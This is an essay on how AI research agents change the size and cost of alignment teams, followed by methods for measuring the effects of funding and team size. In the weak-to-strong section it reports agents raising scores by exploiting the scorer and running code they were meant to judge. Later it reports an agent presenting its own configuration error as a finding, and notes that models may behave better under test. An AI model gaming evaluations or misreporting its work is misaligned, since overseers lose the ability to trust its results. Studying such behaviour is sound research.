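It often helps when one group provides the expensive part of a project and others use it to test their own ideas. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing and access to commercial models alongside cash, so 60 teams don't each have to build their own infrastructure. For AuditBench, one team paid to train the models, and anyone can now test a new auditing method on them.

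## How do AI agents change the size of team that research needs?

Alignment projects have often needed several people because running experiments takes so much work. AI agents can now do much of it. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a code editor and a computing cluster, which it can use for many steps without further instructions. In a typical alignment project, it reads earlier research, proposes a method, writes the code, trains a small model, checks the score and decides what to try next. Several agents can do this at once and share their findings.

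The best evidence on how well this works comes from two Anthropic studies, both done at least partly through its fellowship programme.

### The weak-to-strong study

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had outperformed people on the weak-to-strong problem, in which a weak model supervises a strong one. OpenAI's Superalignment team studied this problem in 2023. Jan Leike, one of the paper's five authors, planned to build an automated alignment researcher when he co-led that team.

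The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between them each method recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{student}} - P_{\text{teacher}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the student's performance after training on the correct answers. The PGR is 0.75 if the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 80%.

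Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the computing power for training.

The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods, while the people were tuning old ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers for scoring, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the test.

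Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human baseline for code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on the production system.

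The agents did best when a person gave each of them a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. Without different starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline. They performed worse when given detailed instructions about how to work.

Some agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. One ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer to each maths question, because that answer was usually correct. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, or worked out test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but had not predicted any of these tricks.

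### Ten alignment failures

Later in 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a more practical job, which was to train bad behaviour out of open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. They chose ten kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise |
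| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is reading |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
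| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They could train a model for about 30 minutes per method, then received a single score based on three to five benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed on each benchmark. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of one gap and 10% of the other would give 20%. If a method failed to improve even a single benchmark, its whole score would be zero.

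For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had never seen. The method targeting deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Across the ten failures, the larger models were 1.8 to 4.7 times the original size.

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours each, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

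This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas. They tried about 150 methods per failure and could learn from each result, while the researchers submitted about four ideas per failure and couldn't revise them. If both groups' scores came from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and conclude that agents can supply promising methods in far greater numbers than people can.

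In a better test of human guidance, 30 new runs each started from one of the researchers' ideas. They did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents different human ideas didn't help either, though it had in the April study. One possible reason is that every agent could already read a large literature on these failures.

The most striking result involved a model much closer to one people use. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This raised the early version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, while Anthropic presumably had many other aims in training the released model.

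The methods may also have side effects. In the main experiments, instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but their samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

They acknowledge that benchmarks and automated audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to score. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot more reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some dangerous failures may have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet, and others may only appear after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment much slower. They also say their 28 researchers may not represent the best in the field.

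### What an author count now measures

The second study has three authors, but its agents proposed 1,601 methods. One person testing a method every working day would need more than six years to test them all. Another paper with three authors might involve no agents, so author counts are becoming a poor measure of how much work a project took. Researchers could report agent-hours and computing costs next to the author list, as Wen and colleagues effectively did.

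An author count may still show how many people contributed judgement. It could even become more useful for testing whether small groups have more original ideas, since fewer people would be listed as authors just for running experiments.

An hour of an agent's work isn't worth an hour of a researcher's, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October, agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can still need substantial correction.

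OpenAI also asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. A Russian summary of the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts agents' work at 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. If that work were as good as a person's, each researcher with agents would do the work of 6.7 people. The survey had only 101 respondents and asked about a hypothetical trade, but the gap between 1.7 and 6.7 is large enough to suggest that agent-hours greatly overstate the benefit.

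One reason for the difference may be that agents speed up only part of a project. If they do a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If agents do 60% of the work 100 times faster, the project goes only about 2.5 times faster, because people still have to do the other 40%. Adding more agents can't remove this limit. The economist Philip Trammell also points out that standard models of technological growth ignore how hard it is to divide research among many workers and combine the results (summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

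If each project needs fewer people, an organisation with enough money and good questions can run more projects rather than shrink. OpenAI's documented human effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers, while its use of agents was growing quickly. Part of the reason for the increase was a security incident in July.

### Who can afford the agents?

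The two Anthropic studies were cheap by the standards of AI research. The April project cost $18,000, a little more than two months of the computing budget MATS gives each fellow. In the later study, an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding training hardware, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost at most $960 per failure, plus training. Wen and colleagues have also released their code and data, so a small non-profit could do similar work on small models.

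Using agents all day is much more expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000. At the median rate, a MATS fellow's monthly computing budget would last just over three days. That rate comes to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days, which is probably more than a researcher's salary at most non-profits. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do, which gives it another advantage.

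OpenAI's researchers also said they would give up 40% of their headcount to keep their agents, but only 30% of their computing power. So they seem to value computing power slightly more than colleagues. If that is true in alignment research too, agents will help small groups do more, but will help rich organisations even more. Only Anthropic could have run the experiment on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, however much an outside group spent.

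### Choosing problems and checking results

Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic suggests that cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. This seems plausible when researchers can use a reliable score to pick the best of 150 attempts. Someone still has to choose the problem and design the score. Chen and colleagues, for example, manually inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark.

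Agents do much worse without a score. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents proposed some impressive directions but abandoned the most ambitious ones within a day, often because of tests on poor or artificial data. They then added caveats to weak findings instead of changing course, and left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

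Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself. The researchers disclose all of this. They also spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to understand what had gone wrong, so checking even two results can take a lot of human work.

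Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found similar weaknesses in newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

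In the October round of the same tests, GPT-6 Astra made an error that an automatic score might miss. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person who saw only the final report might well have believed that finding.

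These weaknesses may not last. The best average score in Epoch's tests was 65% in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% in November. But for now, people seem to supply most of the important ideas. According to the Russian summary, OpenAI's safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though models helped carry them out.

In 2024, employers told MATS that they needed "iterators", researchers who develop existing agendas. AI agents could reduce that demand, because this is the work they do best. Demand may shift towards people who can start an agenda or notice when a result that looks good is wrong.

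### More output on fewer topics

AI tools may also affect which subjects people study. The largest study of this is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature* 649, 1237–1243, 2026). The study covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 of them as using AI.

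Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. The range was measured by placing each paper as a point in a space where similar papers are close together, then comparing how far samples of AI and other papers spread. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that researchers were crowding around popular problems without building on one another's work.

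The narrowing is small and applies to the papers that used AI, so it doesn't show that science as a whole became narrower. Hao and colleagues think it happened mainly because AI is easiest to use where data is plentiful. They can't fully establish cause and effect, and they left out computer science. Most of the papers also used older methods such as image classifiers, which can't choose their own experiments.

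Still, agents could narrow alignment research in a similar way, but toward problems that are easy to score rather than those with plentiful data. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, which the agents had found in the literature. This lack of variety didn't seem to hurt the methods' scores, but a sycophancy benchmark can't reward the discovery of a different problem. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) suggests that AI may make it easier to search near existing ideas and harder to search far from them, with an unclear overall effect on creativity.

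People can push agents to find more novel methods. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged sufficiently novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. In the behaviour audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking than the method that won without the novelty requirement, but worse on sycophancy.

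Hao and colleagues also found that teams using AI were smaller, averaging 5.6 people instead of 6.9. Most of the difference was in junior scientists. Teams using AI had 31% fewer of them, and 11% fewer established scientists. Some of this may be because analysing data takes fewer people than laboratory work. But if agents have the same effect on alignment teams, there will be fewer junior jobs where people can learn to choose problems and check results, just as those skills become more valuable.

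## How could anyone tell whether team size or funding made the difference?

AI agents are changing the size of research teams before anyone has established how much size mattered. To isolate the effect of team size or funding, you would need to know how the same project would have gone with a different team size or budget. Nobody can observe that, and comparing projects that had different teams or budgets can be very misleading.

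### Selection and credit

Researchers choose their teams, and funders choose whom to fund. Strong researchers attract collaborators and grants, rich employers can hire large teams, and researchers move to problems that are ready to be solved. Teams also tend to grow when a project is going well, so a long author list may be partly a result of success.

Suppose that 10% of projects on ripe problems succeed and 1% of projects on unripe problems do, regardless of team size. If 80% of large teams and 20% of small teams work on ripe problems, 8.2% of large teams will succeed and 2.8% of small ones will. Large teams will succeed nearly three times as often, even though size made no difference.

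Grants have the same problem. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (2009) compares the papers of successful and rejected grant applicants. After the decision, the winners' papers had an expected citation count 32% higher than the losers', but the winners' earlier papers already had a 25% advantage. Someone who looked only at the later papers would credit the grant with a lead that mostly existed beforehand. The winners had no such lead in economics.

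Credit for an advance is also hard to assign to one project. Academic teams of three worked on RLHF in 2012, followed by a team of six in 2017 and a team of 20 in 2022. If each step depended on the one before, removing any of them would have prevented the final result, so each team and its funder could claim full credit. Adding up those claims would count one breakthrough three times. Giving each team a third of the credit would correct the total, but it would ignore whether another group was about to do the same work.

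### Why breakthroughs are too rare to count

Suppose 1% of projects succeed under one funding policy and 2% under another. The better policy is twice as good, which would matter enormously if anyone could detect it. The number of projects needed under each policy is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The answer is about 2,300 projects under each policy, or 4,600 in total. Coefficient Giving made 226 public AI safety grants in 2025, so at that rate it would need more than 20 years.

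A smaller comparison could easily make the worse policy look better. With 100 projects under each policy, you would expect one success under the worse policy and two under the better one. The worse policy would produce at least as many successes about 39% of the time.

More common outcomes are much easier to study. If the success rates were 20% and 40%, about 80 projects under each policy would be enough to detect the difference. So in practice, researchers have to measure something that happens often and hope it is related to breakthroughs.

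Even then, a trial can take a long time. In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) worked through an imaginary trial in which a British health funder chose some projects by lottery and others by committee. To have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations in the benefit to patients, the trial would need 264 funded projects, and therefore 1,320 applications if a fifth of them succeeded. A funder that could enter 180 applications a year would take 7.3 years to award the grants and would have its final results in about year 17, which few people working on alignment would consider soon enough.

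Citations are common enough to count, but their averages are unreliable because a few papers get most of the citations. If two programmes publish 20 papers each, and every paper gets 10 citations except one that gets 2,000, the programme with that paper averages about 110 citations per paper and the other averages 10. The whole difference comes from one paper, whose success may have been partly luck.

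For most measurements, halving the typical error in an average takes four times as much data. For citation counts, it takes about eight times as much if the share of papers with more than $x$ citations falls in proportion to $x^{-1.5}$.

Medians and ranks are more stable, but the exceptional paper a funder was hoping for barely affects them. In the example, both programmes have a median of 10. A sensible compromise is to report the median and the share of papers above a high threshold that was set before the results were known.

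### What citations, adoption and costs measure

Alignment research ultimately aims to make very capable AI systems safer, but systems far more capable than today's don't exist yet, so every available measure of its success is a stand-in. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that alignment researchers also have to show that harmful behaviour is absent, which is harder than showing that a system can do something. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 uses, you would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and a model might behave better when it detects a test.

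Citations measure how much people discuss a paper. Riedel and Deibel compare them to popularity on Twitter, where the most discussed topics aren't the most important. More elaborate citation measures don't avoid the problem. Huang and Xie found that the apparent effect of team size changes direction depending on which index is used.

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, published in December 2020, was an early attempt to compare the output of safety organisations, partly to help donors assess them. It covers research on the safety of "transformative AI", meaning AI with very large effects on the world. Its core is about 360 papers and other formal works from 2016 to 2020, by 17 organisations including DeepMind, OpenAI, CHAI and MIRI. When several organisations had supported a paper, Riedel and Deibel split the credit and citations equally among them, because they had no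 practical way to work out who had contributed what.

The database's compilers were wary of drawing strong conclusions from any of the data, because technical output seemed to fall in 2020 and they couldn't explain why. They left blog posts out of the comparison, which would understate the output of an organisation that published mainly on forums. The results also depended on what counted as safety research. In the discussion of the database, one compiler called some papers by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks borderline, reasoning that people would probably have done the same work without any concern about transformative AI. Whether work would have happened anyway is a reasonable question when assessing a grant, but it is a strange reason to leave a useful paper out of a list of safety research.

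A newer database, described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, uses AI to summarise far more of the literature. It is meant to help people and models find relevant papers, so it doesn't show how to divide credit either.

Adoption by developers is better evidence that a method works in practice. But companies are most likely to adopt methods that also improve their products, and they don't always disclose what they use. Measured by adoption, RLHF would score very high and corrigibility close to zero, even if corrigibility turns out to matter more.

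Cost per paper is the easiest measure to game. A group that splits one result into three papers cuts its cost per paper by two thirds. AI agents will make this worse by making papers cheaper to produce, including papers nobody needs. The figure also leaves out salaries paid by a university or company.

Surveys of former fellows can reveal things that publication records don't, such as whether a mentor's advice changed someone's plans, but they can't show what that person would have done otherwise. MATS suggests treating its own voluntary survey as evidence about the upper bound of the programme's impact. Sending the same survey to rejected applicants would make it much more informative.

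### Can experts recognise good research?

Asking experts to rank research avoids some of the problems with counting, as long as they can tell which work is good. The evidence on whether they can is discouraging, though most of it concerns predictions about proposals rather than judgements of finished work.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reviews several studies of grant panels. For 6,873 American heart and lung research grants, reviewers' rankings were almost useless for predicting which would lead to a paper in the top tenth by citations, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. In Australia, 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have been rejected with a different set of reviewers. Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of public funding on research output*, likewise found no systematic evidence that New Zealand's Marsden Fund could predict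 which of its second-round proposals would succeed. But the much larger NIH study by Li and Agha found that scores were informative, so panels probably vary a lot in usefulness.

Wang's own study is closer to alignment because it uses reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR. It tests which of 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR between 2017 and 2024 would have been best to accept. With room for 10% more papers, choosing those with the best average scores gave a mean citation rank 7.75 percentile points higher than choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. Choosing papers with one such reviewer worked about as well as a lottery.

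This suggests averaging several experts' ratings rather than relying on one person's excitement. But Wang tested the ratings against citations, so an important paper that nobody cited would count as a mistake by the reviewer who liked it. Wang could also verify later citations for only about 70% of the eligible papers.

### Replication

A replication tests whether a result is true, which citations and expert opinion can't do. It doesn't show whether the result matters, but a false result is unlikely to be a useful breakthrough.

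Navaie looked for independent checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers: four on RLHF, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim, though nine substantively discussed their own limitations or remaining risks.

With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share with an independent check runs from 0% to 27.8%. Navaie also classified the papers alone. A full study is under way, with at least 30 papers and a second person checking the classifications.

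Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. I think the measure is too narrow to support this, because a paper can't cite a replication that comes out a year later. The original report on emergent misalignment would probably fail the test, although at least two other teams soon reproduced the effect. A better study would take a set of older papers and search for later attempts to replicate them. AI agents could also attempt many of the replications, which would make it practical to use replication as an outcome when comparing grants.

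### Near misses and near winners

If a funder scores its applicants, those just above the cut-off should be nearly the same as those just below it. Any later difference between them is then probably due to the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared junior scientists who narrowly won NIH grants worth about $1.3 million over five years with those who narrowly missed them. Before the decision, the two groups looked alike on everything the researchers measured. A near miss gave an applicant about a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. But among those who stayed, 16.1% of the near misses' papers in the first five years were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the near winners' papers.

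The near misses may have done better because rejection drove out the weaker researchers among them. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed near winners with many papers but few hits until the losses in both groups were equal. The near misses still did better. Wang and colleagues also compared medians to check that a few famous papers weren't responsible for the difference.

This surprising result shows why a study must follow everyone who applied. Looking only at those still publishing would miss the main harm of rejection, which is that some people stop publishing. The result doesn't mean that funders should reject people for their own good.

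MATS already collects the scores for such a study, but the choice of cut-off matters. Suppose applicants who just qualified to apply to individual mentors had a 10% chance of a place, and those just below the cut-off had none. Qualifying would then make so little difference that a study would need 100 times as many people as one where it guaranteed a place. It would be better to compare the last applicants each mentor offered a place with the first on the waiting list, and combine the results across mentors.

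### Lotteries

A lottery gives a fairer comparison because chance alone decides who wins. New Zealand's Explorer Grants allowed the first such test of medical research funding. According to HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, researchers followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers and received 6% more citations.

The study was too small to tell whether the money had an effect. The 95% interval for papers runs from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants could have reduced output by a third or raised it by more than a third. The British Academy has used a lottery for its small research grants since 2022, and outside academics are analysing the results.

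Comparing winners with losers measures the effect of a grant, but it doesn't show whether a lottery chooses better projects than a committee, which Stafford and colleagues' imaginary trial was meant to test. Evidence on that comes from 1000 Ideas, an Austrian programme for risky research that draws winners from proposals a jury has judged fundable. Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, reports that citation outcomes varied more among 1000 Ideas projects than among those in the funder's ordinary programme. About a quarter of the winners said their project had not met its original objectives, though some of these projects produced new methods or collaborations that a count of papers would miss.

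You would want more variation from a programme that takes risks. But the lottery may not have caused it, because 1000 Ideas also asks for riskier proposals and gives smaller, shorter grants than the ordinary programme.

### Sudden changes in funding

When a funder suddenly cuts its budget for reasons unrelated to the research, you can compare researchers who lost funding with those who didn't. The usual method is to subtract the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group. If affected researchers go from ten papers to seven while the others go from ten to nine, the estimated effect is a loss of two papers.

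*Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, applied this method to researchers at 22 American universities, using temporary cuts of at least 40% in federal funding for a researcher's narrow field. The cuts reduced publications by about 15%, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more highly cited. The cuts also roughly doubled a researcher's chance of being named on a patent, while private funding rose. So the source of funding seems to affect the kind of work people do as well as the amount. The effects came from researchers without recent grants, which makes this explanation more convincing because they were the most vulnerable to the cuts.

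Funding changes affect researchers' careers sooner than they affect the rate of breakthroughs. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied laboratories that depended on a single NIH grant and found that a funding gap of more than 30 days raised the chance of staff not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, a relative increase of 40%.

This method can detect people avoiding a subject. In early 2025, news spread that US agencies were checking grants for words such as "diversity" and "climate crisis". Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, compared economists at universities that relied more and less on federal money. Papers from the more dependent universities became 2.5 percentage points less likely, relative to the others, to use the flagged words when discussing gender, race or the environment. The decline also appeared in papers that didn't acknowledge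 federal funding, which suggests that people were censoring themselves. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant when Rohner and colleagues classified authors only by their own university.

Researchers could study Coefficient Giving's influence in the same way, by checking whether groups that get most of their money from it changed topics more than other groups did after it announced a change in priorities. That might reveal projects people dropped before applying for a grant.

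The collapse of FTX is a less useful natural experiment, partly because other funders replaced some of the lost money. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave $753,162 to help individual grantees through the transition.

Shocks to team structure are harder to find. *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation* (2026) uses a 2012 change in which the US National Science Foundation let more projects with several institutions apply for funding. It compares papers from the two years before the change with papers from the two years starting in 2012, 41,458 in total. But all the papers had NSF funding, so there was no unaffected group to show what else had changed. The study also measures its outcome with a version of the disputed disruption index.

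### Blind ratings of early and late work

Experts may rate a paper highly because a famous person wrote it. To avoid this, they could rate anonymous summaries of each researcher's work from before and after a grant, in random order and without knowing which is which. Comparing each researcher's later work with their earlier work removes the effect of fixed differences in ability. A control group is still necessary, because most people improve with experience.

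I found no study that has done exactly this. The nearest example is 1000 Ideas, which removes applicants' names from proposals. In a field as small as alignment, raters will recognise some of the work anyway. They could report which work they recognised, and the researchers could check whether the results change without those ratings.

### A study that a fellowship could run

A fellowship with 120 places could run a useful study in its next round. It would fill 60 places as usual. For each of the other 60, a mentor would name two applicants who seemed about equally good, and the fellowship would choose between them by lottery. No applicant would be entered in more than one lottery. This wouldn't reduce the number of places, and every fellow would still have a mentor who wanted them.

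Before the draw, the organisers should save each applicant's scores, best existing work, other offers and a one-page description of what the applicant would like to study. They should also publish the main outcome measure and the planned analysis. Stafford and colleagues consider choosing the outcome measure in advance as important as the randomisation.

The comparison would include all 60 winners and all 60 losers, even those who turned down a place, joined another fellowship or left the field. It would therefore measure the difference that an offer made, given the other opportunities people had, which is what a funder needs to know.

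The main outcome could be a blind rating of each person's best new work after two years. Three experts with no connection to the fellowship would rate each piece, and anyone who had produced nothing would get the lowest rank. The organisers would also record who proposed the idea behind each piece, while people still remembered, and whether each person was still working on alignment. After five years, they could check whether outside teams had reproduced the main results or built on them.

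At an hour per rating and $150 an hour, rating all 120 people would cost $54,000. Rating their earlier work as well would bring the total to $108,000, which is less than the stipends and computing budgets of four MATS fellows. One round could detect a large effect, such as an increase from 30% to 55% in the share of people leading their own project. Three rounds could detect an increase from 30% to about 44%. Neither would detect a small change in the number of breakthroughs, and the comparison would miss any benefit that spread to the whole field, because the losers would share in it.

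Testing team size would take much longer. The organisers could randomly assign half of the 120 fellows to work alone and half to teams of four, with the same money and mentoring per person. They would then compare each team's project with the best project from a group of four people working alone, so that both sides used the same number of researchers. One round would provide 15 teams and 15 groups, enough to detect only a very large difference, about one standard deviation. Ten rounds could detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Several fellowships could complete ten rounds between them within a few years if they used the same rules and pooled their results.
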